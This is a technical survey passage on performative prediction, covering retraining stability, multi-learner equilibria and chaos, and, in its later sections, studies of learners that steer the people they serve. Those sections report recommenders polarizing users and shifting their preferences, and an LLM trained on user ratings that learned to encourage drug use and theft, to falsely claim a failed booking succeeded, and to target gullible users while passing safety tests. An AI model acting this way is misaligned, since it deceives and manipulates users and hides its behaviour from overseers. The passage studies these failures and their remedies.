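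Chen and Huang's regularizer dominance condition generalizes this. It requires the bonus to be strong enough, relative to the environment's reaction, that every stationary policy (one that no small change improves) maximizes the return plus the bonus. They also assume that every policy spends at least a share D of its time in each state. Under these conditions, the method gets within τ of the optimum with high probability. The number of policy evaluations needed is proportional to log(1/τ)/τ⁴, so halving τ takes about 16 times as many. Each evaluation must be accurate to within order τ², so if the learner averages sampled returns, halving τ takes about 256 times as many trajectories in total.

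Increasing λ can't always satisfy the condition, because the bonus also depends on which states the policy visits, and therefore on the transitions. With 5 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, no λ satisfies the condition unless the sensitivity of the transitions is below about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, even if D is at its maximum of 1/5.

Chen and Huang's experiment has these dimensions, but its transitions have a sensitivity of at least 0.26. The reward for an action equals the policy's probability of choosing it, and λ is 0.5. Both methods started from the uniform policy. Retraining stayed at that policy, while the new method increased the return both with and without the bonus.

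The comparison is less informative than it looks because the uniform policy is stable, so retraining couldn't move away from it. Without the bonus, the uniform policy returns 5, while always choosing the same action returns 20. With the bonus, the returns are 18.9 and 20, so the uniform policy isn't optimal for that objective either.

By symmetry, the uniform policy is also stationary for the new method, so regularizer dominance fails, since that condition would make every stationary policy optimal, including this one. The new method probably left the uniform policy because a Frank-Wolfe step doesn't shrink with the estimated slope, so even a tiny error in the estimate was enough to change the policy. However, the theorem applies to the policy with the smallest estimated room for improvement, which here could well be the starting policy. The experiment shows that the method can find better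 policies than retraining, but not for the reason the theorem gives.

### Costs outside a simulator

In that experiment, the learner tried 1,000 directions in each of 401 rounds, which required 802,000 policy evaluations. It calculated each return exactly from the known environment. A real institution would have to deploy each altered policy, wait for people to react and measure a noisy return. Performative Policy Gradient needs only one deployment per round, but 1,000 rounds would still take decades on a platform that releases a few dozen models a year. Computing time would hardly matter on that schedule. Basu and colleagues report that each round took 11 to 12 seconds to compute, compared with 13 and 24 for the two retraining methods.

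Noise limits how small the alterations can be. Suppose individual drivers' rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the service shifts x by 0.05 each way, it needs about 5,000 drivers per deployment to estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.1, and if it shifts x by only 0.005, it needs about 500,000. Larger shifts need less data but give more drivers a route that the service doesn't expect to be best for them. Since drivers share the roads, the service also has to test the two versions one after the other, and a change in the weather between tests could look like an effect of the policy.

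Measuring too early biases the result towards the stable policy. Suppose only a fifth of the change in congestion happens before the service measures the returns, and traffic settles fully between tests. The estimated slope is then 0.5 − 0.8x − 0.16x, which is zero at x = 0.52. The service would stop there, well above the optimal 0.3125, with a return of 0.543 instead of 0.578.

Modeling the response reduces the number of deployments a learner needs, but an error in the model can make the learner update its policy in the wrong direction, as in the runaway case. The guarantees for both methods also depend on how the environment would react to policies that nobody has deployed. A learner could check those reactions only by deploying the policies or by relying on its model of the response.

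## Several learners acting on the same population

Competing lenders score the same borrowers and retrain their models. When borrowers rearrange their finances to satisfy one lender, they also look different to every other lender, so each retraining changes the data that competitors learn from. A lender that tests how borrowers react to its model usually ignores this and treats its competitors as fixed.

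Narang and colleagues call this setting a decision-dependent game. Each of n learners chooses its own parameters, and learner i's data come from a distribution that depends on the parameters of all n. Navigation apps that forecast the same traffic share one distribution. Universities have different distributions because each receives its own applications, written by students trying to please several universities at once.

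In a stable equilibrium, every model is the best fit to the data that all the models together produced, so retraining changes none of them. In a Nash equilibrium, no learner can lower its loss by changing only its own model, when the loss is measured on the data that would result from the change. With one learner, a stable equilibrium is the stable model and a Nash equilibrium is the optimal model.

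Let εᵢ be the most that learner i's data distribution can move per unit change in the combined list of everyone's parameters, and let βᵢ and cᵢ be the smoothness and strong convexity of its loss. Narang and colleagues proved that if each loss depends only on the learner's own model and data, and

√( sum over learners of (βᵢεᵢ/cᵢ)² ) < 1,

then exactly one stable equilibrium exists, and retraining by all learners at once converges to it. Each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by at most the left-hand side. With one learner, the condition is εβ/c < 1 again.

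### More learners in the one-dimensional model

Suppose n learners predict the same outcome and each has a gain of b, so the average outcome is a + b(θ₁ + … + θₙ). After one round of retraining, all learners make the same prediction θ, and the next round changes it to a + nbθ. Each further round therefore multiplies the change in the prediction by nb. The following constructed cases use a = 1 and start with all predictions equal to 0.

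| Learners | Gain of each | Total gain | Successive predictions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0, 1, 1.4, 1.56 | settles at 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0, 1, 1.8, 2.44 | settles at 5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64 | runaway |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75 | growing oscillation |

The general condition gives exactly this cutoff. If all n predictions rise by 1, the combined list of predictions moves a distance of √n and the mean outcome moves by n|b|. Each εᵢ is therefore √n|b|, and the square root of the sum of their squares is n|b|.

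In the third row, a lender could run a perfect experiment on its own borrowers, find a gain of 0.4 and wrongly conclude that retraining is safe. The runaway comes from all three lenders retraining together, and the experiment would hold the other two fixed.

A single learner can't stop the runaway by knowing its own gain, b, either. It can use b to choose the prediction that will be exactly right if the others don't change theirs: (a + b × the sum of the other predictions)/(1 − b). But if all three learners do this every round, the factor is (n − 1)b/(1 − b), or 1.33, so the predictions diverge faster than under retraining.

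If predictions must stay between −10 and 10, the three learners can get stuck at 10, where outcomes average 13. A single learner with a gain of 1.2 could reduce its error by lowering its prediction, because outcomes would fall faster than the prediction. If only one of the three learners lowered its prediction, outcomes would fall by just 0.4 for each unit, so its error would grow. All three predicting 10 is therefore a Nash equilibrium as well as a stable one. They would all be exactly right at −5, but they would have to move there together.

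With negative gains, the learners overshoot together. If each moves only a fraction η of the way towards the latest mean outcome, the common error is multiplied by 1 − η(1 + n|b|), so the predictions converge only if

η < 2/(1 + n|b|)

At b = −0.5, three learners need a step size below 0.8, and ten need one below 0.33. With η fixed at 0.1, the predictions settle with up to 37 learners. Each new learner lowers the limit for all the others, and the learners may not know how many of them there are. When the total gain is above 1, no step size works, as with one learner.

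Learners can also avoid overshooting by taking turns. If only one of them retrains at a time, the data reflect the last n models published, just as a population of n late groups reacts to the last n models. The predictions then settle for any b between −1 and 1/n, so at b = −0.5 they settle for any number of learners.

Adding a learner can make retraining more stable, because influences of opposite sign partly cancel. For example, a learner with a gain of 1.2 diverges on its own. If a second learner has a gain of −0.5, perhaps because its predictions trigger countermeasures, the total gain is 0.7 and both learners converge.

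### What learners gain by allowing for their own influence

In these examples the stable point is also a Nash equilibrium, because a forecaster that matches the mean outcome has no error left to remove. Pricing is different, as in Narang and colleagues' example of competing ride-hailing firms, where demand for one firm falls as its own price rises and also depends on its competitor's price.

In a constructed example, two firms each face demand of 10 − 2 × (own price) + k × (competitor's price). Each firm maximizes its revenue minus a penalty of twice its squared price. A firm that retrains treats the latest demand as fixed, so it sets its price to a quarter of that demand. At a Nash equilibrium, each firm also accounts for the demand it loses by charging more.

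| k | Outcome | Price | Payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stable equilibrium | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | Nash equilibrium | 1.43 | 8.16 |
| 1 | best common price | 1.67 | 8.33 |
| 1.5 | stable equilibrium | 2.22 | 9.88 |
| 1.5 | Nash equilibrium | 1.54 | 9.47 |
| 1.5 | best common price | 2.00 | 10.00 |

Firms that ignore their own effect on demand charge more than the best common price. Firms that allow for it charge less than that price, because neither counts the customers that its own high price would send to the other. At k = 1.5 the second error is larger, so both firms earn more if neither takes its own influence into account. Narang and colleagues describe the comparison of the two equilibria with the best joint outcome as an open question, and this example shows that the order can go either way. (A high common price is good for the firms, of course, and not for their passengers.)

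A learner also gains less from allowing for its own influence as the number of learners grows. Suppose n navigation services each guide an equal share of the drivers in the earlier two-route example. A single service does best by sending 31% of its drivers along route A, which gets congested. At the Nash equilibrium, the share is 42% with two services and 57% with ten, because each service's drivers bear only part of the congestion it causes. The share approaches the stable 62.5% as n grows.

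### Finding each kind of equilibrium

Learners can reach a stable equilibrium by each retraining on its own data or by taking one gradient step per deployment. Narang and colleagues' guarantee for gradient steps on the full distribution requires the root in their condition to be below about 0.29, while their bound on the number of examples for stochastic steps requires it to be below 1/2.

A Nash equilibrium is harder to find, because each learner must account for its own model's effect on the data when it computes the slope of its loss. The guarantees also require the game to be strongly monotone. Roughly, this means that if the learners move away from the equilibrium together, following their own losses downhill must, on the whole, bring them back towards it. The three learners with a gain of 0.4 don't meet this condition, because following its own loss downhill takes each one further away.

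Narang and colleagues prove that a game is strongly monotone if the root is below 1/2 and the part of the slope that comes from the moving data meets a similar condition. They concede that these requirements are strong. A game can be strongly monotone without meeting them, as in the pricing example with k = 1, where the root is 0.79.

The methods for such games differ in what a learner has to know:

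- A learner that observes only its losses can try random changes to its model. To get within an expected squared distance of τ, this takes on the order of d²/τ² rounds, where d is the number of parameters.
- If the data respond linearly and each learner knows its own effect on them, stochastic gradient steps need on the order of 1/τ rounds.
- If the learners don't know their effects, they can estimate them on the way, which takes on the order of d/τ rounds. In every round they deploy their models once as they are and once with random noise added, and regress the change in the data on the noise.

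With 100 parameters and τ = 0.01, the first method needs about 100 million rounds and the third about 10,000, ignoring constants. In a simulation of two competing election forecasters, the method that estimated its effects converged about as fast as the one that was given them. The researchers chose parameters that satisfy their monotonicity condition, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when the condition fails. Their framework also assumes that every learner sees the others' parameters, but competing lenders rarely publish their models.

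### Which learner influences which

A single number for the total influence can be misleading when influence runs mostly one way. In a constructed example, a large lender's model affects the borrowers that a small lender sees, but the small lender has no effect on the large one. The small lender's best fit moves by 1.5 per unit change in the large lender's model, and each lender's best fit moves by 0.4 per unit change in its own model. The root in Narang and colleagues' condition is then 1.6, so the condition fails.

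Retraining still converges. If both lenders start with an error of 1, the large lender's error falls to 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064 in the first three rounds. The small lender's error rises to 1.9, then falls to 1.36 and 0.78, and keeps falling because the small lender's actions do not feed back to it through the large lender.

*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses this structure to give a condition under which joint retraining converges. It collects the influences in a matrix Γ, whose entry Γᵢⱼ bounds how far learner i's best fit can move per unit change in learner j's model. For any two runs of joint retraining, the list of distances between corresponding models after t rounds is at most Γᵗ times the initial list. These distances shrink to zero if the spectral radius of Γ, the factor by which repeated multiplication by Γ eventually grows or shrinks a vector, is below 1.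 There is then exactly one stable equilibrium, and retraining converges to it at a linear rate.

For the two lenders, the spectral radius is 0.4. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's example, the learners form a ring and each influences only the next. With four learners and an influence of 0.6, the older condition gives 1.2 and the new one gives 0.6. However, Γ contains only the size of each influence, so it doesn't account for influences that cancel each other. For the learners with gains of 1.2 and −0.5, its spectral radius is 1.7, even though they settle.

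Mahrous and Di Pietro also construct noisy systems with a spectral radius of 1 + s, for small s > 0, in which they claim that any learners using only their own local information suffer an excess loss that grows in proportion to time. They claim this growth only for a period of order 1/s, or about 100 rounds at a spectral radius of 1.01. The result covers specially built systems, so a spectral radius above 1 doesn't mean that a given system will fail.

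Related conditions exist for other settings. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found a spectral condition that is both necessary and sufficient, but only for a linear model with squared loss on a network. In 2022, Li, Yau and Wai studied learners that cooperate to reach a consensus. Their condition, like that of Narang and colleagues, uses a single number. Cooperation can help, as in a constructed example where two lenders with separate, equally large populations must agree on one model. If the populations have gains of 1.2 and 0.4, the shared model has a gain of 0.8 and settles, while the first lender's model would diverge on its own.

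All these conditions depend on quantities that an institution can hardly measure. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, replace the product βᵢεᵢ with one number, the most that the average slope of learner i's loss can change per unit change in the deployed models. This avoids estimating Wasserstein distances, which can require exponentially more samples as the dimension of the data grows. Retraining converges if the square root of the sum of the learners' squared numbers is below the game's strong monotonicity constant, which plays the role of c. The new number is never larger than βᵢεᵢ, so for the same constant the new condition is never stricter than the old one.

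Their algorithm estimates these numbers during retraining and adds curvature to the losses where necessary. They report that it had lower losses and converged faster than five other methods in games about prediction, oil production and ride-hailing prices. "Arbitrary" in the title means learners don't need a formula for the population's response. As with ε, a jump in the response can make the new number infinite, and the changes seen so far give only a lower bound on it. The added curvature can also move the equilibrium, as the penalty did in the routing example.

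### From a stable equilibrium to chaos

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study what happens when learners with a good equilibrium update too aggressively. Their learners all predict the same outcome, like hedge funds that forecast a price and move it by trading on the forecast. For a case with features x, the outcome is

(θ₀ − λ₁θ₁ − … − λₙθₙ) · x + noise

where θ₀ describes the outcome without any influence and λᵢ > 0 is the influence of learner i, such as a fund's capital. The minus signs make the feedback self-negating. L is the sum of all the λᵢ, or the collective influence. Each learner uses a linear model whose weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

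Since all learners fit the same data with the same squared loss, they have identical models at a stable equilibrium. Piliouras and Yu show that if no feature is redundant, there is exactly one such equilibrium, and it also minimizes the learners' total loss. The only remaining question is whether the learners reach it.

The learners use exponentiated gradient, a multiplicative rule like Hedge. In every round, each learner multiplies each of its weights by exp(−η × slope of the loss in that weight), then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Learners may use different step sizes η and start from different models.

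If the steps are small enough, the weights converge exactly to the equilibrium, even though the steps never shrink. The theorem doesn't specify how small they must be. It requires all weights to start above zero and the ratio between the learners' step sizes to stay bounded, and it excludes some borderline equilibria. The proof uses a potential function, a single convex function of all the learners' weights. Its slope in learner i's weights is λᵢ times the slope of that learner's own loss, so learners that update separately still descend the same function.

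With two features, and with learners that share a step size and a starting model, the system reduces to one number p, the weight on the first feature. In the paper's simulation, the features are independent with variances of 3 and 7, and the equilibrium is p = 0.7. Each round then changes the log-odds of p by

−20η(1+L)(p − 0.7)

A small error in p is multiplied by 1 − 4.2η(1+L) each round, so the equilibrium becomes unstable when η(1+L) exceeds about 0.476. If η is 0.05 and every learner has an influence of 1, the equilibrium is stable with at most eight learners.

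This is the same overshooting as in the one-dimensional model, where the factor was 1 − η(1 + n|b|) and the swings grew without limit. Here the swings can't keep growing, because p must stay between 0 and 1. With L = 14 and η = 0.05, a run that starts at p = 0.2 continues with 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985, 0.472, 0.965 and 0.340.

Piliouras and Yu prove that for any fixed step size, however small, the two-feature system becomes chaotic once L is large enough. They use Li and Yorke's definition, under which a system is chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points such that any two runs from the set come arbitrarily close to each other again and again, but also keep separating by at least some fixed distance. To prove this, they find a run that rises in its first step and is below its starting point after its third. Such a run implies that the system has a cycle of length three, and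 Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that such a cycle implies chaos.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the uncountable set can be so small that a randomly chosen starting point almost never belongs to it, and nearly all runs may end in a regular cycle. The paper also claims that small perturbations grow exponentially, which doesn't follow from the theorem. Its key lemma excludes features with equal variance, although the theorem as stated includes them.

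The chaos does not depend on competition either. In the proof, all learners start with the same model and remain identical, so they act like one learner with influence L, and Piliouras and Yu note that the result also covers a single learner. With several learners, however, L can become large without anyone intending it. For example, a fund that never changes its own step size can end up in an unstable market because other funds enter.

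In simulations of 100 rounds, the learners converged when the steps were small, but at L = 14 and η = 0.05 both the weights and the loss swung irregularly. Both patterns persisted when the learners estimated the slope from samples of 10 or 100 cases. 100 rounds are too few to distinguish chaos from a long cycle, but either would be a problem for anyone who relied on the forecasts.

### Stable joint mixtures

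Farina and Perdomo show that their result on no-regret learning also holds for several learners, again without limiting how the population reacts. For each learner, the others are part of the environment, and the no-regret guarantee holds whatever the environment does. If every learner runs a no-regret algorithm for T rounds, the single-learner bound on the stability gap therefore applies to each of them.

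The result is a joint mixture, which draws one of the T rounds at random and deploys all the models from that round together. Game theorists call a similar arrangement a coarse correlated equilibrium. Drawing each learner's model separately could make the mixture unstable. Suppose two navigation apps each recommended the main road in half the rounds but never in the same round, and both correctly forecast free-flowing traffic. If each app drew one of its past models independently, they would recommend the same road half the time, and their forecasts would then be wrong.

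This theorem and the chaos theorem are compatible because they concern different learning rules. Exponentiated gradient has no regret only if its steps shrink over time or are set smaller for longer runs. Piliouras and Yu keep the step fixed while the collective influence grows. If their simulated learners with L = 14 used steps of 0.05/√t in round t, η(1+L) would be below the 0.476 cutoff from the third round on, and p could settle.

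With the fixed step, the learners do have regret, but it reflects only about 13% of the extra loss caused by the swings in p. The log-odds of p stay within a bounded range, so their changes average zero over a long run, and p averages exactly 0.7 even if it never settles. The best fixed model for the pooled data is therefore also p = 0.7. Let V be the mean squared distance of p from 0.7. A learner's average loss is 290V higher than that fixed model's loss on the same data, but 2,250V higher than it would be if all the learners had stayed at the equilibrium. The first gap is smaller because the fixed model is scored on data that the swings have already made harder to predict.

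The lower bound that Mahrous and Di Pietro claim doesn't contradict no-regret learning either, because they measure loss against the best response to each round's data instead of against one fixed model. In the threshold example, the average regret of retraining on all past data goes to zero, with predictions close to 1/2 and outcomes of 0 or 1. But a model fitted to each round's outcome would have no loss, so by their measure the learner's loss is about 1/4 in every round.

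A stable joint mixture can be a bad outcome for everyone. The three learners stuck at a prediction of 10 have no regret, although each is wrong by 3 in every round.

### Performative Markov games

In a performative Markov game, several learners choose policies in a shared environment whose rewards and transition probabilities depend on all the deployed policies. Mandal extends the local and global notions of stability to this setting.

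Local stability again needs no assumptions about the environment or how the learners' goals are related. Each learner runs weighted per-state Hedge on its own, and the local gap shrinks at the same rate regardless of the number of learners. The gap still excludes mistakes in states that the deployed policies never reach.

Global stability is harder to reach with several learners than with one. Even if the environment never reacts, each learner faces transition probabilities that depend on what the others do. Mandal reports a two-player example in which local and global stability differ without any performative effect.

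There is a global guarantee for potential games, in which a single function of everyone's policies changes by exactly as much as a learner's return whenever that learner alone changes its policy. Learners that each improve their own return therefore all ascend the same function, much as Piliouras and Yu's learners all descend one. The navigation services that divide drivers between two routes play such a game, because an extra driver from one service lowers another service's return by as much as an extra driver from the second lowers the first's.

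If the deployed policies also change the environment, the potential function itself shifts while the learners climb it. According to Mandal, Sahitaj and colleagues began the study of independent learning in this setting in 2025. Mandal's own result is for learners that each follow the gradient of their own return and project the result back onto the set of valid policies. With n learners and S states, the global gap after T rounds is of order κ√(Sn/(T(1−γ))) until it reaches a floor of order

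κ√(Sn) × ε_L

Here κ measures how much the share of time spent in each state can differ between two sets of policies, and ε_L measures how strongly the potential reacts to the deployed policies. If κ and ε_L stay the same, quadrupling the number of learners doubles the floor. Further rounds of learning don't lower the floor, which disappears only if ε_L is zero.

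## When anticipating one's own influence becomes planning

A learner that follows the full slope of its risk counts both its prediction errors and the way its model moves the data. If the population reacts at once, all of that movement happens in the round of the deployment. If the population has memory, today's model still affects the data many rounds later, and the learner has to decide how many of those rounds to count. Three kinds of learner differ in this respect:

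- The retraining learner fits the latest data and ignores its influence.
- The one-round learner allows for its model's effect on the current round's data and ignores later rounds.
- The planner minimizes its total discounted loss over all rounds, with discount factor γ.

The planner faces the Markov decision process that Izzo and colleagues identified, in which the population is the state and each deployed model is an action. A memoryless population carries no state from one round to the next, so planning for it is closer to a bandit problem, where the payoff of each choice doesn't depend on earlier choices. In both settings the learner observes a whole dataset and not just its loss, which is why Kehrenberg and colleagues expect specialized algorithms to learn more efficiently than general reinforcement learning. Retraining solves neither problem because, as Brown and colleagues point out,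 it only exploits the latest data and never explores.

### A forecast with memory

In a constructed example, a firm forecasts its customers' orders, and customers who order more also order more regularly. Let x describe their habits, which move a share δ of the way towards the latest prediction each round:

x(t) = (1−δ)x(t−1) + δθ(t)

Orders have mean 1 + 0.5x and variance 0.25(x−6)². This is the one-dimensional model with a = 1 and b = 0.5, plus a variance that shrinks as x approaches 6. The expected squared error in a round is

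(1 + 0.5x − θ)² + 0.25(x − 6)²

The retraining learner sets θ to the current mean, 1 + 0.5x. Once habits settle, x equals θ, so θ = 2. The forecast is then right on average, and the whole risk of 4 comes from the variance.

To find where the planner settles, suppose that x = θ and the learner raises a single prediction by a tiny amount h. This has two effects:

1. The forecast error changes in the same round, which changes the loss by (θ − 2)h.
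2. Habits rise by δh in that round, δ(1−δ)h in the next, δ(1−δ)²h in the one after, and so on. When x = θ, each unit of x changes the loss by (1 − 0.5θ) + 0.5(θ − 6), which is always −2. With discounting, the total change is −2δh/(1 − γ(1−δ)).

At the point where the planner settles, the two effects cancel, so

θ = 2 + 2δ/(1 − γ(1−δ))

The table shows this value for populations that react at different speeds.

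| δ | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 3.82 | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 3.05 | 3.83 | 4.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.02 | 2.18 | 3.01 | 4.00 |

The γ = 0 column shows the one-round learner. The last column shows the patient limit, where the planner reaches the model with the lowest long-run loss. At θ = 4, orders average 3, so the planner is deliberately forecasting 1 too high. That error adds 1 to the risk, but the variance has fallen from 4 to 1, so the total risk is 2.

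At δ = 0.1, the risk is 3.62 for the one-round learner and about 2.45 for a learner with γ = 0.9. How far the learner steers therefore depends largely on its horizon when the population reacts slowly. The horizon makes no difference if the population reacts at once, and even the one-round learner then steers all the way to 4.

Steering a slow population means accepting higher losses at first in return for lower losses later. If a firm with δ = 0.1 switches from 2 to 4 and stays there, its loss jumps from 4 to 7.22 in the first round, because customers' habits have hardly changed yet. The loss doesn't drop below 4 until the ninth round, and it takes 21 rounds for the firm's total loss to fall below what it would have been at 2.

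This suggests a way to interpret the experiments on real learning algorithms. A learner behaves like a planner if it accepts a worse result now to reach a state that brings better results later. Repeating whatever got a good response straight away shows only that the learner was rewarded for a reaction, even if that reaction harms people.

### Short-sighted learners inside a longer loop

At δ = 0.1, setting γ to 0 removes nine tenths of the steering, which suggests short-sighted training as a safeguard. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether such training is enough. They call an incentive hidden if some behaviour would improve performance but the learner would not learn it, however long it trained. They worry that changing the training method could reveal the incentive even though the loss or reward stays the same.

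One of their tests resembles the forecast example. A learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance in the next round. A learner fails the test if it makes this error in one round to reduce its error in the next.

In the other test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's by 1. Always cooperating earns 0 per round and always defecting earns −0.5, but a learner with γ = 0 should still defect.

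Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly changes the learning rates. With large populations, this often produced the behaviour that the short horizon was supposed to prevent. Larger populations and shorter intervals led to more failures.

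This is partly because the outer loop works on a longer timescale than the learners inside it. With a different outer loop, which adjusted the learners to maximize reward summed over the interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round.

But population-based training failed even with an interval of one round, so its longer timescale can't be the only cause. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation between a learner's current and past actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is probably receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation, and selection favours it.

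The same correlation can mislead a single learner without any outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning (a standard method that estimates the value of each action) kept cooperating 80–90% of the time at γ = 0. It tended to repeat its last action, so most of its defections followed defections and paid −0.5, while most of its cooperative actions followed cooperation and paid 0. Its averages therefore made cooperating look better, although defecting always pays 0.5 more than cooperating after the same previous action.

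None of these learners calculates the later effects of its actions. In the experiments with an outer loop, selection produces the behavior that planning would otherwise produce. A company could set up such a loop without noticing, by training short-sighted models and choosing among them with a long trial. Suppose the firm in the forecast example tests constant forecasts of 2 and 4 on two separate groups of customers whose habits both start at 2. If it compares total losses, it will choose 2 after a trial of up to 20 rounds and 4 after a longer one.

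Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner accepts a higher loss now to change its environment, another learner gets the later benefit. If the forecasts of 2 and 4 swap customers every round, both groups' habits end up near 3. The forecast of 2 then has an average loss of about 2.55 and the forecast of 4 about 4.34, so selection favours the forecast of 2.

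In two tests, context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection every round, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

Context swapping did not work well in their third experiment, a simulated news recommender. In the simulation, showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training, with 20 recommenders and selection every ten steps, improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests and the mix of users more. Users would have changed under any recommender in this simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can increase the change. At equal accuracy, selection was associated with larger changes only when accuracy was above 60%, and with smaller changes when accuracy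 was low.

### Recommenders that look ahead

Recommenders can narrow users' tastes without planning, as in earlier simulations of degenerate feedback loops. Training a recommender by reinforcement learning adds an incentive to change tastes, because the system is rewarded for future clicks. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use the term "user tampering" for cases where such a system manipulates users' opinions to increase long-term engagement.

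In the simulation, a recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing content from the opposing side made users more likely to click on content from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This rule is a greatly simplified version of evidence that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization.

A Q-learning recommender learned a strategy with several stages. In the first quarter, it mainly showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing items, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter, it mainly showed them right-wing items, although few of them clicked on these. In the second half, it mainly showed them left-wing items, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it left centrists alone because it couldn't polarize them.

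The second stage is evidence of planning, because the recommender gives up clicks to get more later. A user might start out clicking on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of right-wing ones. The recommender loses about two clicks by showing right-wing items for a quarter of the session, but it could gain up to five over the second half because the user then clicks on more left-wing items.

The practical gain seems to have been small, since a simple rule that recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as evidence that safer policies can compete. But about a third of the rule's random recommendations to a partisan user come from the opposing side, so accidental polarization may have contributed to its success.

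The simulation used a form of Q-learning that provably converges to the best policy. It therefore shows that tampering is optimal when polarization works in this way, but not that a commercial system would learn to tamper with real users.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared recommenders with short and long horizons. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy with the recommendations they expected. Users with certain preferences also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender's choices by users' current preferences (engagement), by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The penalized versions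 maximized the sum of all three scores.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained with reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but its recommendations scored below zero when judged by users' initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. Its effect is a by-product of maximizing immediate engagement, while the extra shift under reinforcement learning comes from the longer horizon. The researchers chose an environment where the incentive to influence users would be visible, so the size of the difference is weak evidence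 about real platforms.

### Chatbots trained on users' reactions

Developers can also train language models on ratings from users, such as a thumbs up or down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose behavior was almost entirely acceptable at the start. In each iteration, the latest version of the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations that those users had rated especially high or low.

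Harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations. When users said they wanted to take drugs or commit theft, and rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, which users couldn't check, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

The model also learned to treat users differently. The researchers gave some simulated users a background that suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and let only these users reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognize them and behaved properly with the rest. A test on average users could easily miss this.

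In most of this, the model is rewarded for a user's reaction. The conversations had one or two turns, and the simulated users gave feedback the same way in every iteration. The model could therefore learn which users were easy to please, but it could not make users easier to please in later rounds.

In the setting closest to planning, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience and rated later replies more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. The reward did come through a change in what the user did, but it came within the same conversation, and the model didn't have to get a lower rating first. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic.

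They also let the trained model write down its reasoning before it answered. Some of this reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often it justified the behaviour that training had rewarded, so it is weak evidence of a plan.

Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into training reduced harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

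### Remedies and their costs

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse how a system's planning horizon affects its behaviour when it can change the preferences people judge it by. In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which gives the assistant a reward of −100, but it makes him a believer, and each later one brings a reward of 100. Showing them becomes worthwhile once the horizon is longer than two steps. The researchers also prove a more general result for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back after changing from one to the other. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than the best achievable without it, causing the change is always optimal over a long enough horizon.

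Clickbait, by contrast, increases engagement now but makes users distrust later recommendations, so a recommender with a horizon of one step always chooses it, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A short horizon can therefore leave out the harms of influence as well as the benefits. It also keeps the recommender from pursuing legitimate goals that take several steps to achieve, and an outer loop may undo the restriction anyway.

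Penalizing a system for changing people leaves its planning horizon unchanged. In the 2022 simulation, the penalty greatly reduced the preference shifts caused by reinforcement learning, but it also cut engagement by 30%, which the researchers describe as a slight loss. In practice, a platform would have to predict how users will change under a recommender it hasn't deployed. To make such predictions, the researchers trained a model of users on simulated interaction records. The model ranked the penalized and unpenalized recommenders correctly, but it overrated the harmful one, giving it a total score of 8.91 instead of 6.33.

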